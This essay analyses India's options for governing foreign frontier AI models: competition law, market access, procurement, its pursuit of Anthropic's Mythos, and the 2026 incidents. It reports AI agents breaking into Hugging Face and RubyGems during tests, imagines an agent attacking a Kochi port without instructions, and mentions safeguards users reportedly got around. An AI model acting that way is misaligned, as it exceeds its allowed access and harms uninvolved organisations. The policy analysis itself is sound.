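India's Competition Act covers conduct abroad that affects Indian markets. In October 2022 the Competition Commission of India fined Google about ₹1,338 crore for abusing Android's dominant position, and Google then loosened the terms on which it licensed Android to Indian phone makers. The commission could also investigate a frontier developer that forced Indian companies to buy its cloud services together with its model.

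It could not do so on the ground that the model was dangerous. Competition law could even hinder safety, since the Act restricts agreements between competitors that limit supply or technical development. If three frontier developers agreed to delay models with advanced hacking abilities until banks had repaired their systems, an Indian customer might complain that this was a cartel. Business Standard reported in September 2026 on a similar American lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

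### A cyberattack on a port

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a general-purpose model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks with little human help. The company sells it in India. Weeks later, an agent running on the model breaks into the network of a port in Kochi and disables the software that controls the cranes.

**During training**, Indian officials can lawfully demand very little. From May 2027 they could ask whether the company had used its Indian customers' personal data properly. CERT-In could request the results of any hacking tests, but it would have to rely on the untried argument about forecasting, and the company could probably refuse without penalty. No official can require a test, inspect the model or order the company to stop training, and officials may not even know that the model exists.

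**At release**, CERT-In can repeat its request with more authority because Indian computers now use the model. If the service is an intermediary, the company must follow the content rules and appoint people to handle complaints. The government can also block the service under section 69A if it can justify doing so on grounds of national security, defence or public order.

To justify a block, the official needs evidence that the model is dangerous. The best evidence would be tests by the company itself or by an Indian evaluator. But the company need not publish its tests, and there is little sign that India has an evaluator able to do them. No law lets the official approve the model on condition that it passes an examination. A credible threat to block it might still persuade the company to accept tests that no law requires, so the power could be more useful for bargaining than as a ban.

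Indian law is quite strong after the attack. The port must report the break-in to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it, and so must the developer if it notices. CERT-In can demand logs and technical help from both. The government can block the model, and the police can investigate unauthorised access and damage as crimes under section 66 of the IT Act. The port can seek compensation under section 43.

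Much depends on who caused the attack. If a criminal in another country instructed the agent, that person has committed an offence under Indian law, though finding and extraditing them may take years. If the agent attacked the port without instructions while doing routine maintenance for a customer, it is hard to identify an offender, because Section 66 requires someone to have acted dishonestly or fraudulently, and probably neither the customer nor the developer did. The port would be left to argue in a civil claim that one of them had caused the damage. The guidelines' committee admitted in 2025 that it was an open question how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users.

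Even after an attack disables the port's cranes, the official cannot order the company to retrain the model or stop selling it in other countries. Blocking the model in India would not protect the port if the next attacker is in Brazil.

Contracts could fill part of the gap. Tripathy expects intermediaries that use another company's model to pass their legal obligations on to its developer by asking for warranties, audits and compensation if something goes wrong. A large Indian bank or telecoms company could also insist on seeing a model's cyber test results before buying. But a small business that buys a standard subscription has to accept the developer's terms.

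### Market access, public contracts and data centres

India can also act against foreign developers without an AI law. Its most dramatic option is to exclude them from the Indian market. By banning TikTok, the government showed that it is willing to cut off a very popular foreign service, and it still acts against individual apps. In October 2026, it extended an order against Bitchat, a Bluetooth-based messaging app, ahead of planned protests, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026).

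Blocking ChatGPT would harm India much more than blocking TikTok did. TikTok's users could switch to other video apps within days, but no Indian model can match ChatGPT, and many Indian companies have built products on foreign models. If the government also blocked Claude, Indian programmers would become less productive than their competitors abroad. Users who could afford it would use virtual private networks, which make an internet connection appear to come from another country.

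India's threat to exclude developers from its market is more credible against one developer than against all of them together. If India excluded one for refusing to share its safety tests, customers could switch to a rival of similar quality, and the rival would have a good reason to cooperate. If all the frontier developers refused together, India would have to either give in or do without the best models. Low revenue per user weakens the threat only somewhat, because the developers are in India for growth.

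Public procurement is a gentler option, and probably the one India should try first. A ministry buying an AI system can write almost any reasonable safety condition into the tender, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, a promise to report serious incidents worldwide, or access for the IndiaAI Safety Institute. The government already makes cloud companies pass a security audit before they can sell to its departments. It can also refuse to use a product, as the finance ministry did in January 2025 when it told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices.

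Requiring safety tests in a government tender needs no new statute. The requirement can apply before a ministry uses the model, though usually after the developer has released it elsewhere. It would mean fewer bidders, higher prices and some delay, so a strict tender for a farming helpline could leave farmers waiting for a better service. The guidelines' committee warned that officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases. If nobody in a ministry can judge whether a safety test is serious, the requirement will add little besides paperwork. A developer that finds the terms too demanding can also sell to private customers instead.

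Data centres give India a different kind of leverage, because they put the hardware that runs a model within Indian jurisdiction. The central and state governments influence these projects through land, electricity, planning approvals and tax concessions. In return, they could ask a developer to protect its model weights to a high standard, keep logs in India and let Indian evaluators test the models that run there. OpenAI's planned capacity with Tata would be an obvious place to start.

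Google said in October 2025 that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam. An Indian state that attached demanding safety conditions to such a project might lose it to another state or to Malaysia. India's bargaining power grows after construction, because a company can't move a finished data centre. But if a government promises easy terms and then tightens them, the next company will notice. The conditions would therefore have to be in the agreement from the start, when the company can still withdraw.

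Even a well-negotiated agreement would mostly affect models that run in India. Data centres in India would give Indian officials no authority over a training cluster in Texas. A developer could also keep its newest model on American servers and serve Indian customers from there.

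## India's effort to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company would not release it to the public. No Indian law could compel Anthropic to share the model, so India asked Anthropic and the US government for access. CERT-In had access by early November. In the meantime, the US government had shown that it could cut off access to Anthropic's newest models worldwide with a single order.

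A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers did not intend, such as reading other customers' bank records. A tool that finds these mistakes can help a bank fix them or a criminal exploit them, so Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations took part at first, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026).

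### From April to November 2026

Indian payments companies were among the first to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that by 17 April Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, the parent company of Paytm, were pressing for access so they could test their own systems. By the end of the month, the Indian government was discussing access with Anthropic and the US government. It had also reportedly told CERT-In and the agency that protects critical infrastructure to speed up their preparations, according to Elets' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026).

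In early June India seemed to have gained access to Mythos. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and unnamed sources told the news agency PTI that fewer than ten Indian organisations, including some government agencies, had secured access. But on 5 June Swaminathan J, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, said he was still waiting for operational details, according to Asia Insurance Post.

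A week later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and a newer Mythos model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that blocked its use for some topics, but American officials believed that users could get around them. India Gazette's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* reports that Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer worldwide. Indian users therefore lost Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, so the order did not formally cover Mythos Preview, the model that Glasswing members were using.

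S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, raised the matter on 25 June at a summit of the Pax Silica alliance in Washington. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said. American officials assured him that access would not be an issue for "trusted partners", according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that by 27 June the US government had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Lalitagauri Kulkarni of the Gokhale Institute, writing in Business Standard, describes these partners as more than 100 American companies and institutions. If that is right, the first trusted partners were all American, and the assurance to India was about future access.

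Krishnan said on 3 July that India was talking to the Americans about access to Project Glasswing. On 13 July he said that access to Mythos involved a formal process and that American export restrictions were a hurdle. These statements are hard to reconcile with PTI's report that Indian government agencies had already secured access in June. CERT-In may not have been one of those agencies, or Anthropic may have accepted the Indian organisations without yet giving them a working connection. Swaminathan's remark fits the second explanation a little better, but no published account confirms either.

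On 3 November, unnamed IT ministry sources said CERT-In had gained access to Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Access may have begun before that date. The sources did not say which version of Mythos CERT-In had, what it had agreed to in return, or who had approved the arrangement.

Given the hurdle Krishnan described in July, Washington probably had to consent, or at least not object. Anthropic may also have needed less persuading by then, because in October it had merged Project Glasswing into a broader verification programme and widened access for security teams it had vetted, as Ghosh (2026) reports in *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models To More Cybersecurity Teams*. No source connects that change with CERT-In's access, but the possibility of a connection makes it unclear how much Indian diplomacy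 achieved.

There is little evidence about the conditions of the tests. The newspaper's summary above PTI's story cites a senior official as saying that CERT-In is using limited datasets in an isolated environment, but the story itself contains neither detail. Its sources mostly describe future plans. They said CERT-In would "slowly route anything we want to test", because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". They reported no results, perhaps because the work had hardly begun.

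Their caution makes sense, because to check a program, CERT-In has to give the model the program's code, and the model returns a list of ways to break in. A leak of either would help attackers. Elets also mentions reports that unauthorised users briefly gained access to Mythos through private online forums in the spring.

### The 60 to 70% estimate

Without waiting for access to Mythos, CERT-In set up a sandbox, or "war room", where officials used other AI models to look for software flaws and worked out how to fix them. Krishnan called this a dry run.

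He also said on 3 July that existing models could carry out around 60 to 70% of the testing exercise without Mythos, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later, IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that the substitute models offer an estimated 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities, rather than that share of the testing exercise.

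Those are different claims, because if 65 of the 100 checks on CERT-In's list are routine, an ordinary model can complete 65% of the exercise and still fail the other 35%. Neither report names the substitute models, mentions a benchmark or explains the calculation. CERT-In was still negotiating for access to Mythos at the time, so it is unclear how it could have compared the models directly. The earlier version is easier to believe, as a rough official estimate of how much work could start early.

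Even if the capability figure were accurate, relying on the substitutes could leave serious flaws open to attack. For example, if Mythos would find 20 serious flaws in a payments app, the substitutes might find 13 of them. Fixing those 13 would be well worth doing, but an attacker with a model as good as Mythos could still get in through any one of the other seven.

The war room could also be useful as practice. Krishnan pointed out that many known flaws in widely used software remain unpatched because fixing them seems unimportant or too expensive. An agency that has practised choosing which flaws to fix first, and getting the owners to fix them, will make better use of any model it is given.

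### The Reserve Bank and financial risk

Banks were the government's most immediate worry. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met senior bankers to discuss Mythos, and the Reserve Bank and CERT-In reportedly took part, according to Entrepreneur India's *Mythos is Coming to India*. She asked the Indian Banks' Association for a coordinated way to respond quickly to threats linked to the model, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*.

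In late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were already testing software for weaknesses that Mythos might expose. Infosys was working on patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

The Reserve Bank put the concern into its half-yearly Financial Stability Report on 30 June. The relevant chapter, the Reserve Bank of India's *Regulatory Initiatives in the Financial Sector* (2026), divides the risk from frontier models into three parts:

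- **Operational risk**, which the bank considers the main one. Automated cyberattacks could interrupt services, cause losses or expose customers' data.
- **Systemic risk** from shared vulnerabilities. If many banks run the same software, one flaw exposes them all.
- **Technology concentration risk**, where institutions depend on a few service providers or on shared infrastructure.

The Financial Stability Report gives the collective view of a committee of India's financial regulators, so it has some authority beyond the Reserve Bank. But it covers frontier models in only three paragraphs near the end of a long chapter, and they do not appear among the highlights in the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI releases the Financial Stability Report, June 2026* (2026). The bank proposes to deal with these models through a draft cybersecurity strategy for the financial sector. It wants financial regulators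 to coordinate with CERT-In, the critical infrastructure agency and "technology oversight bodies", but does not name the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

In a survey for the same report, financial institutions ranked AI-enabled cyberattacks as their most important near-term challenge, according to Outlook Business' *AI enabled cyber attacks emerge as most important near term challenge*. Outlook Money reports that about 93% of respondents depended at least partly on outside companies for essential security tasks, such as monitoring their networks for intruders. An attack on one such company could therefore spread to many banks.

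By September the Reserve Bank was applying the same reasoning to AI developers. *RBI fintech risks* (लारांश, 2026), a Hindi article, reports Deputy Governor Rohit Jain's warning that reliance on common providers of cloud services and AI models could disrupt many institutions at once. Suppose five banks use the same American model to screen payments for fraud. An order like the one of 12 June would stop the screening at all five on the same evening. If all five planned to switch to the same rival model, a second order could make that model unavailable too.

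Access to Mythos reduces the first of the Reserve Bank's risks, because Indian software becomes safer when CERT-In finds its flaws early. But it may increase the third, because if CERT-In builds its work around one foreign model, it will depend on a developer and a government that can each cut off access. The war room gives CERT-In a fallback, provided it keeps the substitute models in use.

### Testing software, not the model

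India treated Mythos as a cybersecurity problem. That was reasonable for this model, because Anthropic had restricted it over cyber risks and CERT-In already had the relevant staff, contacts and legal powers. Some protection would have reached India anyway, since Microsoft and Apple were in Project Glasswing from the start and Indian users get their fixes through ordinary updates. But foreign testers have less reason to examine Indian banking software and government portals.

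Krishnan said the aim was to "stress-test our systems on Anthropic's systems". An evaluator deciding whether Mythos was safe to release would instead test how much it helps an inexperienced attacker, whether users can get past its safeguards, and whether it stays within its instructions when it runs as an agent. If Mythos finds 30 flaws in a tax portal, the portal's owner learns what to fix, but not whether the model would refuse the same request from a criminal.

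The two kinds of test overlap somewhat, because a model's success in breaking into well-defended Indian systems during a defensive test also shows how dangerous it could be. PTI reported that CERT-In planned to understand the model's capabilities and risks before considering wider use. But those tests would inform India's decision about its own use of the model. Nothing on record suggests that Anthropic or the US government asked for India's opinion on who else should have access.

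The cyber approach would not cover a restricted model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens, because pathogen design is outside CERT-In's remit. Kulkarni wants India to consider an independent institution for evaluating frontier models, and asks whether access to them should require a licence. India's Institute would be the natural place for this work, but no published account of the Mythos talks gives it a role.

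### Would a law have helped?

One could also read the case as a success for India's approach. India has no AI statute, but its government gained access to a model that most of the world cannot use about six months after the first reports of talks. Parliament would have been unlikely to pass a law in that time. The European Union already had its AI Act and, according to Entrepreneur India, was also still seeking access.

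A statute would probably not have given CERT-In access to Mythos any sooner. The most obvious provision would require Indian evaluators to test a model's safety before it could be sold in India. Anthropic was not selling Mythos to the Indian public, so it could have complied without changing anything. A law requiring access even for models not sold in India would have conflicted with American export restrictions once they applied, and Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed the US government.

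The American government also acted without relying on an AI safety statute. According to Anthropic, the June order cited national security authorities. The government could enforce it because Anthropic is based in San Francisco, within American jurisdiction. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary for economic affairs, spoke in June of a "gradual measured approach to how we release Anthropic's models", according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). His "we" implied that the government had a say in releasing a private company's models, which no Indian official could have claimed.

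A law would have been more useful for Fable 5, which was available in India. It could have required Anthropic to show Indian officials its safety tests before release and to report any known way around the safeguards. American officials learned of the suspected weakness within days. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Indian government before Anthropic switched the model off.

India has the most control over its own dependence, because reducing it takes no foreign cooperation. Regulators could require banks and telecoms companies to show that essential services would keep running if a foreign model suddenly became unavailable. The Reserve Bank already supervises how banks use outside suppliers, so it could start with its existing powers. The IT ministry sources who disclosed CERT-In's access favoured this approach, saying that sector regulators should go ahead with their own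 rules, which could be "a little tight" where the risks were greatest.

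## The 2026 AI agent incidents and the government's response

While India was negotiating for access to Mythos, several frontier developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI research. According to MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and at first found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Ravindran and Joshi write that Google DeepMind and Meta had similar incidents, and that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

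None of these incidents was catastrophic, and they only partly fit the definition of loss of control. The models acted against their operators' intentions, but as far as anyone has reported, the developers could stop them once they understood what was happening. OpenAI needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to reach a full understanding.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same month and warned that AI could cause human extinction.

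### Official statements in August and September

In an early reaction on 7 August, V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, told the financial sector to strengthen its security before adopting AI at scale, as The Pioneer's *Build AI safeguards before adoption* (2026) reports. He mentioned the Anthropic and Meta agents and remarked that people tend to ignore a risk until it has materialised. He was talking about banks, but the remark also applies to the 2025 guidelines, whose weakness is that they recommend basing India's assessment of AI risk on evidence of harm.

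Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman went further at a fintech conference in Mumbai on 11 September. She warned that AI agents and large language models could bring cyberattacks, manipulation of public opinion and interference in elections, according to *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman Warns of AI Influencing Elections* (Syed, 2026). She also mentioned the Anthropic researcher's resignation and asked whether his warning deserved close examination. She said that unless safeguards arrive quickly and keep up with the technology, society at large has to deal with AI going rogue. *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (The Hitavada, 2026) quotes her as calling this "an unsustainable distribution of risk".

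Sitharaman was right about who bears the risk, but most of her remedies were for companies that use AI. She wanted boards and senior managers to know where their companies use AI and what would happen if it failed, and higher-risk uses to get more scrutiny before deployment. These rules are sensible for a bank, but they would not affect how a developer in San Francisco runs its tests.

The next day, leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, met in New Delhi and adopted a declaration on world affairs in general. It is called the "New Delhi Declaration", as is the AI summit's text of February. It describes AI as offering "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). According to MK, the leaders also called for safety and acknowledged that AI carries risks. This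 went further than the February declaration, but they proposed no restraint on frontier development.

MK's View that the summit missed an opportunity seems a little harsh. BRICS decides by consensus, and The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) describes negotiators working to bridge differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates over a war. The United States is not a member, so the leaders had no authority over the American companies whose models had caused the incidents. But they could still have asked for restraint, and China, which has frontier developers of its own, attended.

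On 17 September the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that every new technology needs regulation and that this regulation is "primarily about user safety". He considered AI harder to make safe than nuclear technology, because it is easier to imagine how to contain something physical. The comparison is reasonable, but "user safety" is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face breach, because the company was not using the models that broke into its systems.

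On 21 September, unnamed sources gave the IT ministry's position to the news agency PTI. They said that India was not at the frontier and that building frontier models had never been its main aim, so it had no reason to pause its research. "The issue is coming up with frontier models," Business Standard quotes them as saying. Asked whether the incidents called for stricter reporting, they replied that companies already had to report cyber incidents of this kind, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines for these reports and the rules on what they must contain.

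On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month, as The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reports.

### The case for the ministry's position

The ministry's narrow claim is correct. If the Indian company Sarvam stopped work on its language models, no frontier model would become safer. India would bear all the losses from the pause and gain almost nothing.

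Delay could do a lot of harm because India has so much AI adoption still to do. *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) reports that 23.1% of firms in the United States were paying for AI tools, compared with 3.5% in India. A district hospital without a radiologist could use AI to read chest X-rays now, and every year of delay would mean more missed cases of tuberculosis. *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, advised India in October to spread existing AI applications across its economy and invest only selectively in frontier capabilities. The ministry already wants to do something close to this.

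Defenders of the position want binding rules for the organisations that use AI, because India can inspect and punish them. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India proposed a rule of this type in October. It would make operators such as Airtel and Jio directly answerable for failures of the AI in their networks, including AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). If an American model misdirected emergency calls on Jio's network, the regulator would have no power over the developer, but it could hold Jio responsible under the proposal. Jio could demand better terms from the developer or change supplier.

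Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X wants rules for models to stay voluntary for now. He told Business Standard that a blanket AI law could burden start-ups and global capability centres, the Indian offices where multinational companies do much of their technology work. He said he would change his mind if an Indian laboratory began training at frontier scale, or if a deployed system caused systemic harm in India in areas such as credit, health or critical infrastructure.

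The condition about an Indian laboratory makes sense, because Indian inspectors could then visit the developer and Indian courts could enforce their findings. The condition about systemic harm is less satisfactory, because it can be met only after the harm has happened and it covers only deployed systems. If a model still in testing in California broke into a hospital network in Chennai and shut down the intensive care monitors, the case would meet neither condition as literally written, since no Indian laboratory trained the model and nobody had deployed it in India. Mangalwedhe may not have meant to exclude such a case, but the 2026 incidents were of this type.

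### The case against it

Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy, accepts that India may not build frontier models yet, but says it "can certainly become the victim of one". He concludes that regulation has to cover what AI can do by itself as well as what it says (Chatterjee, 2026, *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*).

Economists would call the problem an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a more secure test environment would cost a developer $10 million a year and prevent $40 million of expected damage. If only $5 million of that damage would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, the developer saves money by leaving the environment as it is. The other $35 million falls on outsiders. Some may be in India, which has no say in the decision.

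The example makes developers look more indifferent than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, and their leaders have asked for a slower pace. But both have rivals. In Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), the columnist Ajay Kumar argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to slow down alone, because the other might surge ahead. A developer that knows it should spend the $10 million may likewise hesitate if its competitors don't spend it.

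Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured wants a frontier AI regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay unsafe releases. Lower-risk applications would stay under voluntary standards. He thinks industry bodies can agree on common benchmarks but can't provide independent accountability.

A power to delay releases would not have directly prevented the 2026 incidents, which happened in testing and training, because an Indian order to hold back a model does not stop its developer from running it internally. But the power could give developers another reason to avoid such incidents if they had to explain past ones before selling a new model in India. The strength of that incentive would depend on how much they wanted Indian customers.

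Ajay Kumar would add capability thresholds, which the 2025 guidelines lack, and make testing and oversight requirements stricter as models pass them. He compares the thresholds to biosafety levels, which require stronger containment in laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. He also wants officials to have delegated authority to act quickly when a new risk appears, as drug regulators do when they authorise a medicine in a health emergency.

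### Ravindran and Joshi's proposals

One critic, Balaraman Ravindran, chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines. His article with Jayat Joshi appeared on 20 September, the day before the ministry's sources spoke to PTI. Ravindran and Joshi still think the guidelines are well drawn up, but they say India needs experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". They ask for independent checks of AI systems, tiered access and mandatory incident reporting.

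They attribute the incidents to unchecked training runs, and point out that developers raised enormous sums by promising investors artificial general intelligence. If they are right, independent checks are the proposal that most directly addresses the cause. An inspector could check whether a test environment is secure enough before the developer runs a powerful model in it. But India has no right to send inspectors to California, and it has few people it could send.

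Under tiered access, a developer offers its most dangerous capabilities only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This makes misuse by criminals harder, but it would not have prevented these incidents, because no outside customer was directing the models.

Mandatory reporting would go beyond the guidelines, which proposed a national database with voluntary reports. Ministry sources said that a duty to report already exists, but a new requirement could still add to it, because the existing duty does not oblige a developer to tell India about a break-in outside the country, even if the model could do the same in India.

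Such news can take months to come out. MK cites a Reuters report of 11 September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, two months before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, so at least three months passed between the RubyGems attack and the report. Indian programmers also use RubyGems and would have wanted to know sooner.

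The ministry's plan for tighter deadlines would not help much here, because the limit is already six hours and OpenAI needed two months to fully establish what happened. Changing what the reports contain is more promising. CERT-In could ask on its form whether an AI agent was involved, which model it ran on and who was operating it. The victim may not know the answers, so the developer needs to report as well.

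### Stopping harm at the point of use

The 2026 incidents are evidence that India cannot prevent most harm from loss of control by regulating whoever uses an AI system, because they involved no customer whom a regulator could have required to take more care. The ministry's defenders assume that regulating users can prevent most harm, and they are probably right about harm from deployment.

India can also protect potential targets. Nageswaran's advice to secure systems first works against both criminals and AI agents, and it requires no foreign cooperation. But the agents got into Hugging Face, a technology company with skilled engineers, and a district hospital in Bihar is unlikely to keep them out. Good defences would reduce the harm, but developers would still need to take care.

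It is harder to say how often such incidents will happen. Anthropic's three cases in 141,006 runs are equivalent to about 21 per million. This is only a rough guide, because some tests give a model much more opportunity to reach outside systems than others, and a review can miss cases. Neither of the victims MK names, Hugging Face and RubyGems, is Indian. The ministry's position would become much harder to defend if a developer found that one of its models had entered an Indian bank or government department. However, no Indian rule requires developers to search their old test runs for such cases.

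### India's influence on developers

The ministry's critics have the weaker evidence on how much influence India has. The Trump administration opposes a halt, arguing that it could give China an advantage. In late September, Business Standard carried a report that Trump had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from a UK agency. Britain has far more experience than India in testing frontier models and is a close US ally. If the US government can stop American companies from cooperating even with Britain, a request from India may not achieve much. The reported instruction also makes it riskier for India to rely on Britain for frontier testing.

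But developers do pay attention to large markets. Ajay Kumar says the size of the EU's market encourages companies around the world to take its AI Act into account. He thinks India has global reach too, since it has 1.45 billion people and contributes nearly 17% of world economic growth. Those figures overstate its influence over frontier developers, who care more about what Indian customers pay them than about India's share of growth.

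The calls for a slowdown from inside the industry help India somewhat, because it would not have to persuade Amodei or Altman, only help get Washington and Beijing to agree. India belongs to BRICS with China and to the Pax Silica alliance with the United States, so it can at least raise the subject with both. MK wants India to open talks on a temporary agreement with a fixed review date. Under the agreement, independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and a model that crossed an agreed threshold would trigger more testing or a halt.

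That plan is ambitious for a country whose own AI Safety Institute has not publicly tested a frontier model. It seems better to start with Ajay Kumar's suggestion that countries outside the United States and China share information and cooperate on technical verification. India could also ask each frontier developer to promise to tell CERT-In whenever one of its models enters an Indian organisation's systems, since a developer would find that hard to refuse in public.

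India has not publicly pressed developers to slow down, so nobody knows how they would respond. Its diplomacy suggests that it should press them. At the BRICS summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said developing countries must become a "rule shaper" and sought equal participation in setting international rules for AI. The leaders' *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (El Ciudadano, 2026) calls for "greater and more meaningful participation" by developing countries in global decisions. Nine days later, India's IT ministry was treating frontier models as an issue for other countries. If India wants an equal say in the rules for AI, it needs a view on the models most likely to cause a disaster.

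### What precaution would cost

The ministry's sources were answering a question about slowing down AI in India. The ministry's critics mostly want something else, with very different downsides.

If American and Chinese developers slowed down, India would still have all the models it already uses. The head of Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, said in September that Indian companies had five to ten years of AI to implement even if innovation stopped that day, according to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026). This is one industry leader's estimate, but a trade association has little reason to play down the value of new technology. The adoption figures also support the estimate. Indian and American firms can buy many of the same models, so prices, skills and management probably explain more of the adoption gap between 3.5%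 and 23.1% than the quality of the newest model does.

India would still lose something from a pause. Competition at the frontier tends to lower the price of older models, which matters a lot to small Indian firms, and newer models may work better in Indian languages. MK also warns that American and Chinese companies could use a pause to preserve their lead, so he wants India to ask for wider access to AI in return. Sarvam would have time to catch up if only the leaders paused, but if the agreement barred everyone from passing a fixed level of capability, Indian companies could never overtake the companies already at that level.

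A regulator that delayed releases only in India would hurt the country more, because other countries would keep using the new models. If it held back a coding model for three months, programmers in Bengaluru would spend those months competing with programmers in Manila who had it. An Indian bank might also have to wait for a tool that finds software flaws while attackers abroad were already using it. A high capability threshold would spare start-ups that build ordinary applications from doing safety tests themselves, but start-ups that rely on the newest foreign models would still have to wait for them.

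Requiring frontier developers to report incidents would place very little burden on India. No Indian company trains frontier models, so the work would fall on a few foreign companies, some of which have already investigated and disclosed incidents voluntarily. India's need for development is therefore not a reason to oppose the requirement.

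## The October 2026 plan for an AI law

A duty to report incidents to India would need a new law or an ambitious reading of CERT-In's powers. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India should have an AI law, but by 6 December the government had published neither the promised consultation paper nor a bill. His statements so far mostly concern how people use AI, and it is unclear whether the law would cover frontier models.

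The idea of an AI law predates October. On 3 July, S. Krishnan of MeitY raised the possibility of a new law and said that he and Vaishnaw had always meant to regulate "when the time is right", according to Kumar. On 9 July, Krishnan said that the ministry would consult interested groups and start drafting, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026).

In a speech on 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month (Business Today, *‘Time has come’*, 2026). *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the paper would form the basis for India's AI regulations. On 23 October he said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). By then he was promising the paper only in the "coming weeks". As of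 6 December, it was about four weeks past his original deadline.

### Which risks the minister named

In his 8 October speech, Vaishnaw listed cybersecurity, safety, user harm, psychological disorders and deepfakes, according to The New Indian Express. He dwelt on deepfakes, saying they were improving so quickly that people struggled to tell them from genuine material. Most of these harms depend on how AI is deployed. For example, a rule for companion apps can address chatbots that feed a teenager's delusions, whichever model the app uses. Cybersecurity is the exception, because the ability to break into networks is a property of the model itself.

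He went a little further on 23 October. Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a report in Telugu, quotes him as saying that AI must always remain under human control. The report opens with worldwide alarm about models that break their developers' controls and act in secret, but the newspaper supplied that background, not the minister. According to EconoTimes, he also wanted human oversight of both AI systems and their uses, and urged the leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.

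"Human control" could lead to two different laws. One would require a bank officer to approve each loan that an AI system recommends. The other would require a developer to show, before releasing an agent, that it does not resist being shut down. The 2025 guidelines mostly recommended the first kind of control, and Vaishnaw has not said which he means. The published accounts of his speeches do not mention biological weapons or pre-deployment testing. His "threshold" is the level of risk at which he thinks India needs a law, not a capability threshold of the kind the companies promised in Seoul.

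The best sign that frontier models may be in scope is the delay, which the ministry attributes to developments in advanced AI models. Hindustan Times also links it to global concerns about AI and encryption. If officials are worried about models that can break the encryption protecting bank transfers, a law on deepfakes will not address that, and delaying the paper by a few weeks to widen it would be worthwhile. It's also possible that the ministry was late for other reasons and used these developments as an excuse.

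### A reversal or a review?

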